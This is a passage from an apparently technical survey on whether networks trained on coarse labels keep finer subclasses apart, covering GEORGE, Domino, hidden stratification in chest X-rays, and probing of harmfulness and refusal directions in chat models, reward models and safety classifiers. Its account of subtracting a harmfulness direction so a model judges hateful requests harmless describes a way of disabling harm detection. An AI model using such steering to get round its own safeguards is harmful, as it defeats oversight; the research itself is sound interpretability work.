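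To give the classifier more examples, the method then uses the nearest training pictures to guess the superclass of the one labelled picture of a subclass. It gathers 100 similar pictures from that superclass, updating the centre of the group as it goes, and treats them all as members of the subclass. Some will belong to other subclasses, but averaging over many pictures reduces the noise in the estimated mean.

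On living-17, one-shot accuracy rose from 45.6% with the contrastive loss alone to 48.7% with the two new losses, and to 53.4% when the borrowed pictures were added. More than half of the total gain came from the borrowed pictures, which don't change the features. On CIFAR-100, the same three scores were 33.8%, 37.4% and 39.0%, so most of the gain came from changes to the features.

The final CIFAR-100 score is well above the 31.4% that Zhao, Jin and colleagues give for a network trained on fine labels, but that network had no self-supervised or reconstruction loss. A fair comparison would add both, so the higher score doesn't mean that training on coarse labels is better for learning subclasses. On living-17, the network trained on fine labels still scored higher, at 62.7%.

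### Comparisons that are still missing

Zhao, Jin and colleagues report no results for a network trained on coarse labels alone, so the plain baseline has to come from Bukchin and colleagues. The two sets of results differ too much to subtract one from the other exactly. For example, for a network trained on fine labels on entity-13, the earlier paper reports 50.2% and the later one 65.2%, although both trained for a reported 200 epochs.

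Accuracy within a superclass is the most direct measure of how much subclass information a network keeps after coarse training, but Bukchin and colleagues don't report it for the fine-trained network. This makes the coarse-trained network's 37% on living-17 hard to interpret. Chance is 25%, so coarse training would have kept about half of the above-chance accuracy if the fine-trained network reached 50% with one example, but only a fifth if it reached 85%.

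Neither paper tests an untrained network or raw pixels, so some of the accuracy above the collapse limit could come from differences between subclasses that can be read without training the network. The papers also don't measure neural collapse in the networks they probe, so a low one-shot score doesn't show whether the subclasses have merged.

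## Can subclasses be found with no fine labels at all?

The tests in the previous section needed at least one labelled picture of each subclass, so someone had to know which subclasses to look for. Even Yang and colleagues' Cluster-and-Linear-Probe test, which formed its clusters without fine labels, required knowing that each superclass contained two subclasses. Often nobody has a list of the subclasses. This is a serious problem in medicine, where an unlisted subclass may be one that a diagnostic network keeps getting wrong.

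### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use "hidden stratification" for data whose labelled classes contain unrecognised subclasses. A network's accuracy may differ greatly between these subclasses, and its average accuracy may not reveal this. Their example is a DenseNet-121 trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Doctors usually treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray, and 80% of the pneumothorax X-rays in the test set showed one.

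They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random picture with the condition above a random picture without it. For pneumothorax, the AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The network was worse at recognising the condition in untreated patients, whose lives may be in danger. It had presumably learned to use the drain as a sign of pneumothorax.

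A radiologist first found the drains by looking through the network's mistakes, although Nguyen and Kornblith cite this as a case where k-means revealed them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then checked whether clustering could have found them too. They ran k-means on the features of the pneumothorax pictures with two to five clusters, and for each number of clusters picked the two whose error rates differed most. From these pairs they kept the one whose centres were furthest apart. Drains appeared in 17% of the pictures in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster.

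The same procedure failed on a network trained to label X-rays of bones and joints as normal or abnormal. The network's AUC was 0.98 for abnormal X-rays showing metal hardware and 0.76 for those showing degenerative joint disease, but the procedure did not separate these subclasses well. Hardware made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, and degenerative disease made up 12% and 8%.

Chest drains are an easy subclass to find because they help the network predict the label "pneumothorax". Distinguishing a beaver from a dolphin does little to help a network predict "aquatic mammal", so training on that label puts little pressure on the network to represent the difference.

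### GEORGE, step by step

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, turned this kind of clustering into an automatic method called GEORGE. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the superclass labels in the usual way.
2. Reduce the features of the training pictures to two dimensions with UMAP. The alternative is a single number, the position of the features along the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the superclasses.
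3. Within each superclass, fit mixtures of 2 to 10 Gaussian clusters and keep the number of clusters with the best average silhouette score.
4. Split each cluster into five pieces. Keep a piece as a cluster of its own if it is large enough and its pictures have a better silhouette score than before the split.
5. Train a new network to do as well as possible on whichever cluster it does worst on.

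The silhouette score measures how clearly a picture belongs to its cluster. If $a_i$ is the average distance from picture $i$ to the rest of its own cluster and $b_i$ the average distance to the nearest other cluster, the score is

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}.$$

The silhouette score is close to 1 for a picture deep inside a compact, isolated cluster and about 0 for one on the border between two clusters. It can be computed without fine labels, so it can help choose the number of clusters when nobody knows how many subclasses there are.

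Sohoni and colleagues added the fourth step, which they call over-clustering, because standard methods often missed small clusters even when these were well separated. Small clusters matter here because a network tends to do worst on rare subclasses. The fifth step trains a whole new network, not just a new head, by solving

$$\min_\theta\ \max_c\ \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in c}\ell_i(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $c$ for a cluster, $n_c$ for its size, and $\ell_i$ for the loss on picture $i$. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pictures, so it can neglect a small cluster.

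### Why unequal accuracy implies separable features

An example from Sohoni and colleagues shows how a network can fail on a subclass that its features separate well. The example has two features. One superclass has a common subclass centred on $(4,4)$ and a rare one centred on $(-4,2)$, and the other superclass is the mirror image, with centres at $(-4,-4)$ and $(4,-2)$. When the rare subclasses are rare enough, a regularised linear classifier roughly adds the two features and checks whether the sum is positive. In the first superclass, the common subclass scores 8, but the rare one scores $-2$ and is misclassified. Weighting the features by $-1$ and $4$ instead would give both subclasses a score of 12, and training for the worst subclass finds this rule.

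The reverse argument is the basis of GEORGE. Suppose that two subclasses of one superclass are equally common, and that a network classifies a share $x$ of one and a smaller share $y$ of the other correctly. Now sort the pictures by whether the network got them right. Among those it got right, the share from the easier subclass is

$$\frac{x}{x+y},$$

and among those it got wrong, the share from the harder subclass is

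$$\frac{1-y}{2-x-y}.$$

With $x=0.9$ and $y=0.6$, these shares are 60% and 80%. Sorting by mistakes assigns 65% of pictures to the right subclass, compared with 50% for guessing. The network computes its answers from the features, so the features must separate the two subclasses at least this well.

If two subclasses have exactly the same distribution of features, no clustering can separate them, but the network must also be equally accurate on both. Sohoni and colleagues can accept this limitation because they want to repair failures, and the network can't be less accurate on a subclass that is impossible to find than on the rest of its superclass. Equal accuracy doesn't help someone who wants to value dogs differently from airplanes, because the network may classify both perfectly as "airplane or dog" without representing the difference between them.

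When accuracy is equal across the subclasses, the argument also can't show whether they have merged or are far apart. A network that fits every training picture has $x=y=1$ on the training set, so its training accuracy implies nothing about the training features. That could be one reason why strong regularisation improved GEORGE's clusters when Sohoni and colleagues clustered by distance from the boundary. For one dataset they raised the weight decay from 0.0001 to 1, which presumably stopped the network from fitting every picture.

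A large difference in accuracy guarantees only that some rule partly separates the subclasses. Clustering may still divide the pictures along another direction in which they vary more. This may have happened with the bone and joint X-rays, where k-means barely separated the subclasses despite the large difference in AUC.

### What the clusters contained

Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE on four tasks with two superclasses each:

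- Waterbirds: classify birds as land or water birds, where 95% of each kind appear against a matching background;
- handwritten digits: decide whether a digit is below 5, after removing 95% of the 8s;
- skin lesions: classify lesions as benign or malignant, where about half of the benign pictures show a brightly coloured patch;
- CelebA: classify celebrities' faces as blond or not blond, where only 6% of the blond faces are men.

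For each subclass on which the original network did badly, the table describes the cluster that matched it best. Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the subclass, and recall is the share of the subclass that falls in the cluster. The last column divides precision by the subclass's share of its superclass, which is the precision a random selection from the superclass would have.

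| Subclass | Share of superclass | Precision | Recall | Precision relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds on land | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 3.8 |
| Land birds on water | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 6.6 |
| Digit 8 | 0.012 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 45 |
| Benign lesions without a patch | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 2.1 |
| Benign lesions that needed a biopsy | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 3.3 |
| Blond men | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 2.3 |
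| Blond men, features from another network | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 15.5 |

GEORGE reached these levels in every run, except for the digit 8 (80% of runs) and the biopsied lesions (70%).

The results for skin lesions are the best evidence that clusters in a coarse-trained network can match real subclasses. Recall was low for lesions without a patch because they were often split over several clusters. Combining these clusters gives a precision above 0.99 and a recall above 0.97. However, the patch appears only on benign lesions, so it helps predict the label, as chest drains do. One of the no-patch clusters consisted mostly of lesions that had needed a biopsy, which Sohoni and colleagues hadn't been looking for. Similarly, 60% of the runs on digits divided the 7s into two groups written in different styles.

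The figures for birds and faces are much weaker evidence, because in both cases GEORGE clustered the pictures by a single number, their position relative to the decision boundary. Sohoni and colleagues admit that this essentially picks out the pictures the network got wrong or nearly got wrong. The recall of 0.88 for blond men therefore shows that they are concentrated among the difficult pictures, not that they form a group in feature space.

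A cluster with high recall but low precision is also a poor substitute for the subclass. Out of 1,000 blond faces, about 60 are men. The cluster contains about 53 of them, along with about 324 women. If someone used it to give blond men a different value, six out of every seven faces affected would be women's. High recall alone doesn't show that a cluster matches the subclass, because a cluster containing all 1,000 faces would have a recall of 1.

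Such a cluster can still save labelling work. Finding ten blond men to use as labelled examples for a probe would take about 71 pictures from the cluster, compared with 167 from the whole superclass. But someone would have to look at the cluster and recognise that the men make it unusual, even though they are only one in seven of its faces.

### Better accuracy does not require good clusters

GEORGE's final step improved accuracy on the worst subclass of Waterbirds from 63.3% to 76.2%. Sohoni and colleagues report gains of up to 22 points, but that figure comes from a version that gave rare subclasses more weight when choosing the best saved copy of the network. For digits, accuracy on the worst subclass rose from 93.9% to 95.7%, compared with 96.8% when they retrained with the true subclass labels.

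CelebA gives the clearest picture of how much the clusters matter. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training | All faces | Worst subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.7 | 40.3 |
| GEORGE | 94.6 | 53.7 |
| GEORGE with features from another network | 91.5 | 87.3 |
| Retraining with true subclass labels | 92.8 | 89.3 |

GEORGE closed only about a quarter of the gap between ordinary training and retraining with true labels, and the clusters may have contributed little to even that gain. Sohoni and colleagues also retrained networks using the superclasses themselves, or random groups, in place of clusters, and they report that GEORGE did poorly on CelebA even compared with these controls. All the retrained networks had much stronger weight decay than the original, which could explain part of the improvement.

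The other network in the third row is BiT, a general-purpose ResNet-50 pretrained on a very large collection of images. Clustering its features raised the precision for blond men from 0.14 to 0.93 and nearly closed the gap. The pictures therefore contain an obvious division between men and women, which is easy to find by clustering BiT's features but not the hair-colour network's. A probe might still have detected this division in the hair-colour network, but Sohoni and colleagues did not fit one.

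On the skin lesions, by contrast, GEORGE found the subclasses almost perfectly, but retraining with them changed AUC only from 0.922 to 0.912 for lesions without a patch and from 0.875 to 0.876 for biopsied lesions. Retraining with the true labels didn't help either. Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these lesions are simply harder to classify. The retrained network's accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether GEORGE found the subclasses.

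The clusters can also be used to estimate hidden stratification without fine labels, by measuring the original network's accuracy on its worst cluster. On CelebA this was 56.7%, much closer to the true worst-subclass accuracy of 40.3% than the overall accuracy of 95.7% was. However, when the clusters come from distance to the boundary, the cluster nearest the boundary will have low accuracy even if the superclass has no meaningful subclasses. In that case, low accuracy is a reason to inspect the pictures, but it doesn't prove that meaningful subclasses exist.

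### Choosing a clustering without knowing the answer

On the other three tasks, BiT's clusters matched the failing subclasses less well than the coarse-trained network's did, and the 8s never formed a cluster of their own. The architecture of the coarse-trained network also mattered. In Sohoni and colleagues' plots, a simple convolutional network separated the digits well, while a network with only fully connected layers separated them much less.

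Someone without fine labels therefore needs another way to decide which features to cluster, and the silhouette score isn't reliable enough. BiT's features scored much lower than the coarse-trained network's on every task, so GEORGE's automatic selection would have rejected them even on CelebA, where they worked far better. Sohoni and colleagues note that a small set of pictures with subclass labels would solve this problem, but then the method would need fine labels.

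The number of clusters matters less. GEORGE's worst-subclass accuracy on digits was 95.0% with 2 clusters per superclass, 96.3% with 5, 95.9% with 10, 94.4% with 25 and 90.8% with 100. The best result came with five clusters, the true number of digits in each superclass, but choosing the number automatically was almost as good, at 95.7%.

Mislabelled pictures are another problem, because they can also form a small group with many errors. Sohoni and colleagues tested this by giving some pictures the wrong superclass label. A version of GEORGE that discarded small clusters still worked as long as each superclass had fewer mislabelled pictures than its smallest subclass had members. With more wrong labels than that, a real subclass becomes hard to distinguish from a group of mislabelled pictures.

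### Later methods mostly look outside the network

Many later methods also search for groups of examples on which a network fails, called error slices. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compared several of these methods on 1,235 test cases built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each case contained a known group on which a network did badly because the group was rare, many of its labels were wrong, or it lacked something that usually accompanies the label, such as a chest drain, which untreated patients don't have.

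Their own method, also called Domino, takes features $z_i$ from a separate network such as CLIP, which its developers trained to match pictures with text. It then fits clusters by maximising

$$\sum_i\log\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma},$$

where $S_j$ is cluster $j$, $y_i$ the correct label and $\hat y_i$ the network's answer. If $\gamma$ is zero, this is ordinary clustering by features. A larger $\gamma$ favours clusters in which the network makes the same kind of mistake. Finally, Domino picks the phrase whose CLIP features best match each cluster, so that a person doesn't have to guess what the pictures have in common.

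Domino found the known group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and ranked the correct name first in about 35%. It still missed most groups, even though Eyuboglu and colleagues had chosen cases where a failing group existed.

The main score in this research is precision-at-10, the share of a cluster's ten highest-ranked pictures that belong to the true group. For rare and mislabelled groups in photographs, Domino scored 0.639. GEORGE's clustering step came next at about 0.31, using the same CLIP features. Precision-at-10 is useful for finding a few examples to look at, but it doesn't measure recall, so a method can score 1 while missing nearly all of a large group. Its baseline is also fairly high. In tests with simulated predictions, features from an untrained ResNet-50 scored about 0.34, compared with 0.57 for CLIP.

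Comparing different features under the same clustering method is the most informative way to see what a coarse-trained network keeps. On photographs, the failing network's own features scored almost 15 points lower than those of CLIP or BiT. The gap was much smaller when the group depended on something correlated with the label. Eyuboglu and colleagues explain that a network that relies on such a cue will probably represent it. Their X-ray results followed the same pattern, which also fits the chest drains.

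CLIP and BiT also learned from far more pictures, so the comparison with them doesn't establish that training on the labels erased the rare groups. Nguyen and Kornblith's clustering of new datasets suggests that the amount of training data matters. A network trained without labels on all of ImageNet produced purer clusters than networks trained with labels on smaller subsets. When both kinds of network were trained on all of ImageNet, training with labels gave better clusters for cat and dog breeds and for car models.

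*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), however, describes a basic problem with clustering a network's own features. Training encourages networks to ignore variation that is irrelevant to the label, and a hidden group may differ from the rest in exactly that variation. A classifier can still help reveal subclasses in other ways. *Saliency Map-Guided Knowledge Discovery for Subclass Identification with LLM-Based Symbolic Approximations* (2025) clusters time series, such as recordings of insect wingbeats, together with maps of which parts of each signal influenced the classifier. This recovered the subclasses better than clustering the signals alone.

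Most of Domino's successors also rely on outside models. *CASPER* (2026) describes one of them, LADDER, which retrieves sentences about attributes linked to a network's mistakes and then collects the pictures that lack those attributes. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) have a language model propose reasons for failure, such as "bicycle at night". A second model scores how well each object in a picture fits the description. The method keeps a description if errors become more common as the fit improves. On a new benchmark for object detection, its precision-at-10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method. That benchmark is easier than real use in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues corrected every prediction outside the groups their experts had defined, so no other errors could mislead the search.

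These scores don't show whether the failing network represents the groups. Domino needs only the network's answers, so it could find blond men even if the network's features didn't separate them from blond women who were given the same answers.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that explanations from an outside model may not match the real cause of the failure. They return to the network's own representations, but use a network that first predicts concepts a person can understand, such as "dark skin", and then predicts the label from those. Their method clusters the network's mistakes by its concept predictions, and they report better results than earlier methods. However, training such a network usually requires concept labels, which teach it some of the distinctions that a coarse-trained network would have to keep without being told.

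CB-SLICE also clusters only pictures that the network got wrong, so it can't find a subclass without errors. Domino and GEORGE include correct predictions, but their use of errors doesn't help them find a subclass on which the network does as well as on the rest. Finding such a subclass depends on how the features group together. This is unreliable for natural superclasses, since Nguyen and Kornblith found that different training runs gave different clusters. The match between clusters and subclasses also fluctuated substantially during training in most of their networks. It settled down in most layers only with shuffled superclasses, about a quarter of the way through training.

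## Do language models tuned on coarse labels keep the finer kinds apart?

Most of the image classifiers discussed so far started from random weights, so any distinction they made between subclasses had to emerge during coarse training. A language model usually gets its coarse labels after pretraining, when it has already learned to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The words that follow a question about explosives differ from those that follow the start of a threatening letter, so telling the two apart helps the model predict the next word. Developers then tune the model on a coarse signal, such as whether a request is harmful or which of two answers people prefer. The question is therefore whether tuning removes distinctions the model already makes.

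Whether a tuned model keeps the finer kinds apart may depend on what it has to do. A chat model still has to write text, so the difference between explosives and threats is still of some use to it. A reward model outputs a single number, a score for an answer that developers use to train other models. A safety classifier may output only "safe" or "unsafe". These two are more like a network trained on coarse labels, but most of the direct evidence comes from chat models.

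### Kinds of harm inside a chat model

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the chat models Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A transformer computes a list of activations for every token at every layer. They used the activations at two tokens, the last token of the user's request and the last of the formatting tokens between the request and the model's answer. At the first, they subtracted the mean activations for harmless requests from the mean for harmful ones to get a "harmfulness direction". At the second, they subtracted the mean for accepted requests from the mean for refused ones to get a "refusal direction".

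The harmfulness and refusal directions are almost perpendicular in Llama-2, with a cosine of about 0.1. In one test that asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left the answer as "No".

They then computed both directions separately for each category of harmful request. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those of the other categories. For the refusal directions, the average was 0.89.

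These cosines can be turned into rough distances. Suppose the directions for two categories $a$ and $b$ start from the same harmless mean $\mu_0$ and are equally long, with an angle $\theta$ between them. Then

$$\frac{\|\mu_a-\mu_b\|}{\|\mu_a-\mu_0\|}=\sqrt{2(1-\cos\theta)}.$$

At the end of the request, a cosine of 0.6 means that two kinds of harmful request are 0.89 times as far from each other as from harmless requests. Just before the answer, the cosine is 0.89 and the ratio falls to 0.47, so the categories are closer together but still clearly separate.

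The distances don't show how well a probe could separate the categories, because that also depends on the spread within each one. Part of the difference between the two tokens could come from wording, because the last token of a request varies between requests while the last formatting token is always the same.

A further experiment suggests that Qwen2 uses the differences between categories. Zhao and colleagues took requests from the hate, harassment and violence category, asked the model whether they could cause harm, and subtracted a harmfulness direction from the requests' activations. The model answered "No" every time when they subtracted the category's own direction, 52% of the time with the average direction for all categories, and 32% with the direction for political campaigning. The direction for adult content worked as well as the category's own, so the model may treat some categories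 much alike.

The categories also matter for detecting harm. Zhao and colleagues built a simple detector that classifies a text as harmful if its activations are closer to the mean for known harmful requests than to the mean for harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of harmful texts it detected in a moderation dataset from OpenAI, before and after they included a few examples of the relevant kind in the harmful mean.

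| Kind of harm | Llama-2, before | Qwen2, before | Qwen2, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 82.3 | 21.5 | 94.1 |
| Hate | 81.5 | 39.5 | 91.9 |
| Violence | 79.8 | 37.2 | 88.3 |
| Harassment | 86.8 | 34.2 | 94.7 |

The jump for Qwen2 suggests that harmful texts don't form one tight group in its activations. Zhao and colleagues think Llama-2 did better at first because its categories lie closer together, and the cosine similarities support this. But on another dataset, the Llama-2 detector flagged about 65% of safe messages as harmful, so some of its success comes from flagging too many messages.

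These measurements show that chat models still separate several kinds of harm after tuning. But none of the measurements include the same models before tuning, so tuning could have weakened that separation, strengthened it or left it unchanged.

### Many directions or one?

Two other studies seem to disagree about how much refusal directions vary. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed refusal directions for 11 sets of prompts in Gemma-2-9B-IT, at layer 20 and just before the answer. The cosines between these directions were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were almost perpendicular. By the formula above, a cosine of 0.5 would put two kinds of refused prompt as far from each other as each is from harmless prompts.

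This is much more variety than Zhao and colleagues found in refusal directions, but the prompts were also more varied. Some were harmful, while others were incomplete questions or requests for things a chatbot can't do. The directions for harmful and inappropriate content were more alike. The prompts also came from four benchmarks with different writing styles, which could account for some of the differences.

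Joad and colleagues also split the activations into thousands of components, only a few of which are active at a time. Some components were active for many kinds of refusal, and others only for particular kinds. Yet adding any of the 11 directions to the activations raised the refusal rate by a similar amount, for harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. The directions differed mainly in the wording of the refusal. The decision to refuse therefore seems to depend on something the kinds share, while the differences between them remain and affect the wording.

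In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) appear to find the opposite. They trained a linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with an average test accuracy of 90%. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the 55 weight vectors.

This doesn't mean that the 55 kinds have merged. Each probe had to separate one kind of harm from safe prompts, never from another kind of harm, so all 55 could rely on the same difference between harmful and safe. The 95% threshold also leaves room for differences between the probes. If every weight vector is the sum of a shared part and a smaller perpendicular part of its own, the second can be up to

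$$\sqrt{0.05/0.95}\approx 0.23$$

times as long as the first before one direction stops being enough. With only ten prompts for each kind of harm, the probes may also have missed small differences. A better test would train probes to tell kinds of harm from each other.

### Reward models and safety classifiers

A reward model computes the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as $r(x,y)=h\cdot w$, where $h$ is the features at the final token and $w$ is a single weight vector. Answers can therefore differ in every direction perpendicular to $w$ and still get the same reward. The usual training loss for a preferred answer $y_a$ and a rejected answer $y_b$ is

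$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_a)-r(x,y_b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels out. If all comparisons are between answers to the same prompt, the loss gives the model no direct reason to treat prompts about explosives like prompts about threats. This differs from training on the label "harmful", which pulls both towards the same score.

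The most relevant probing study is *Probing Preference Representations* by Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025). They froze reward models and trained linear probes on top-layer features to detect six properties of an answer, including harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. For harmlessness, the probe scored 90.9% on a reward model built from the Llama-3.1-8B chat model, compared with 80.4% on the chat model itself. Preference tuning seems to have made this distinction easier for a linear probe to detect.

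A reward model based on Gemma-2B, however, scored 54.5%, while the Gemma-2-2B model used for comparison scored 68.7%. Two other reward models also scored exactly 54.5%, and the more common label makes up about 53% of the training examples, so all three probes were probably giving the same answer every time. The low score may therefore come from how the probes were trained rather than from erasure. Huo and colleagues trained each probe for a single pass through the data with a small learning rate, which may not be long enough to build up the large weights needed to detect a small difference.

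A harder version of the harmlessness test is closer to a test of subclasses, because it separates minor harm from more serious harm. The Llama-based reward model scored 87.3% and the chat model 75.6%. But minor harm makes up only about 8% of the training examples, so if the test set is similar, a probe that never predicted minor harm could still score about 92%. The overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether the reward model distinguishes degrees of harm.

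Huo and colleagues also probed lower layers in two reward models and found that the top layer worked best. The tunnel effect would suggest the opposite, but the six properties all plausibly influence which answers people prefer, so keeping them should help a reward model predict those preferences. That may not be true of a subclass that makes no difference to the reward.

Preference tuning seems to leave much of pretraining in place, though the evidence is indirect. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama with others built on Gemma. Their scores reflect systematically different values, even when both kinds train on the same source and amount of preference data. Some effects of pretraining therefore reach the output, but this doesn't show which finer distinctions survive.

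Safety classifiers should be the clearest case, because they train directly on a broad label. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) proposes that they concentrate the difference between safe and unsafe content in a few directions, but finds signs that the classifier LlamaGuard-3 spreads it more widely. The study compares only safe with unsafe content, so it can't show whether a classifier separates kinds of harm, such as violence and fraud. A classifier could use a single direction for its label and still separate kinds of harm along others.

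### Does neural collapse occur in language models?

In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) looked for neural collapse during pretraining. They trained 230 small language models, with 3.4 to 205 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Each of the 29,233 possible next tokens counts as a class, so two different contexts followed by the same token are a little like two subclasses with the same label.

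Variation within these classes fell as the models grew and trained for longer, but their measure complicates the comparison between sizes. For two classes with variances $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_{c'}^2$, it is

$$\frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_{c'}^2}{2\|\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\|^4}.$$

The fourth power makes the measure depend on scale. Doubling every feature divides the measure by four, although the classes are no easier to separate. The measure also depends on width. If individual features keep the same typical size, a model with 1,024 features will score one-sixteenth as high as one with 64, even if the relative spread is identical. This could explain some of the apparent collapse in wider models.

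Pretraining is also a poor setting for full collapse. Wu and Papyan point out that the classic pattern requires a small number of equally common classes, consistent labels and training to near-zero loss, and that ordinary language modelling meets none of these conditions. Labels are inconsistent, for example, because the same context can have different correct continuations. More than half of the stories begin with "Once upon a time", but only about three quarters of those continue with a comma. In Abrahao's measurements of larger models, context accounted for most of the variation, which also suggests that pretraining leaves plenty of structure within classes.

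Tuning on coarse labels meets the conditions for collapse much better than pretraining does. It may use only two labels, which can be balanced and fairly consistent, so collapse is possible during tuning even if pretraining never gets close to it. The main condition tuning usually doesn't meet is long training.

### How much does tuning change?

Brief tuning might preserve finer distinctions. In the unconstrained features model without a penalty, gradient descent doesn't change a component of the features as long as the head doesn't use it. This suggests that tuning a deep network on coarse labels will mostly preserve the differences its head doesn't use, but it doesn't guarantee it, because changes in early layers can affect the final features in more complicated ways.

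*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) reports that tuning also changes features unevenly. The features of familiar inputs move more than those of unfamiliar ones, so a head that suits the familiar inputs may fail on the others. Training the head alone before tuning the whole network helps, because the errors that drive the change in features are already small when full tuning begins. This uneven change could shift the features of common kinds of harm while leaving those of rare kinds where they were. That would alter the distances between kinds without necessarily merging them.

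Weight decay, which can slowly remove differences that the labels ignore, is also weak during typical tuning. In *Fine-grained Category Discovery under Coarse-grained supervision with Hierarchical Weighted Self-contrastive Learning*, An, Tian and colleagues (2022) tuned the language model BERT for 20 epochs with a learning rate of 0.00005 and a weight decay of 0.01. Over the roughly 2,800 updates this takes on their largest dataset, decay alone would shrink a weight by only about 0.14% if the learning rate stayed constant. Each update shrinks weights by a hundredth as much as an update at the start of training in the main merged CIFAR-10 experiment.

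An and colleagues nevertheless assume that coarse tuning brings texts with the same label almost to one point, so they add a contrastive loss to keep those texts apart. They tune BERT on broad topics and then use k-means to find the narrower ones, such as 150 kinds of request within 10 domains. This is the closest language equivalent of the image experiments. Their assumption could still be right despite the weak weight decay, because the coarse loss itself can pull texts with the same label together along the directions the classification head uses.

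*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) gives some support to both views. It reports that tuning gathers texts with the same label into a small number of clusters and pushes different labels apart, but that even the higher layers change only slightly. The study doesn't examine the structure inside each cluster, where the subclasses would be.

Other experiments suggest that tuning changes a model's behavior more than its capabilities. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) found that tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over existing capabilities. When they tuned the models again on a task that needed a hidden capability, the capability returned after a few steps. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) similarly uses a synthetic task to study safety training and how safe and unsafe inputs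 cluster. In the chat models that Zhao and colleagues studied, further tuning on up to 400 examples changed how the models responded to harmful requests but hardly affected the internal measure of harmfulness.

If a capability returns quickly with retraining, some of it must have remained in the network, but not necessarily in the final features. It could survive in earlier layers and become usable again once the later layers adapt. Kornblith and colleagues saw something like this in image classifiers. Networks trained with different loss functions performed differently when their features were frozen, but retraining every layer nearly removed those differences.

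### The missing before-and-after test

The evidence fits two accounts. The finer kinds may stay separate in the final features and be lost only in the coarse output, or they may stay separate in earlier layers or at earlier tokens but merge close to the output. The first seems more likely for chat models, because writing their answers still requires the distinctions, and because refused prompts of different kinds still have different representations just before the answer. The second is a serious possibility for safety classifiers, particularly after long training on two labels.

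To decide between them, researchers could tune one copy of a pretrained model on "harmful" and "harmless", and another on the separate kinds of harm. A third copy, tuned for just as long on an unrelated label, would show how much tuning disturbs the features regardless of the label. The researchers would then test how well probes distinguish the kinds of harm at every layer, before and after tuning. None of the studies described here makes this comparison.

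The test would also need a baseline that uses only the words in each request. A request about weapons often contains the word "weapon", so a high probe score could reflect vocabulary that any language model would represent. Requests that describe different harms in similar words would be more informative. For reward models, the test should apply the same probes to answers with equal rewards, so that the reward itself can't explain the probes' success.

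## Can a value attached to a coarse concept be refined later?

Suppose a company trains a network to screen a chatbot's answers, approving medical advice and rejecting legal advice. The company later decides that general medical information and dosing instructions need different treatment. "Medical advice" is then a superclass with two subclasses, and the company wants to refine the value attached to it by giving different scores to subclasses the network has always treated alike.

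In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) studies a more general version of this problem. He considers an agent with a model of the world, which he calls its ontology, and a utility function $U$ that assigns a value to each state in the model. If the agent replaces the model with a better one, $U$ may no longer be defined, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined through the movement of atoms, and then adopt quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic objects.

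His solution is to map each new state $s$ to the old states $t$ it might correspond to, and average their values:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_t P(t\mid s)\,U(t).$$

De Blanc chooses the map so that each model predicts the other's behaviour as closely as possible. In his example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor with four positions, then learns that there are five. The best map he found matches the ends with the ends and splits the middle of the five positions about equally between the two old middle positions. The agent still wants to stand at the right end. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

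This kind of translation carries an old value over to a new model but doesn't refine it. General information and dosing instructions both map to "medical advice", so both inherit its value of 1. They could get different values if the map were uncertain. If dosing instructions had a 20% chance of corresponding to an old category worth 0, they would get 0.8. But that difference would come from how the two models' categories happen to correspond, not from anyone's view about dosing.

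### Three conditions for refinement

In a network, the simplest model of a value is a linear head on the features $h$,

$$V(h)=w\cdot h+b.$$

Replacing only this head can refine the value if three conditions hold:

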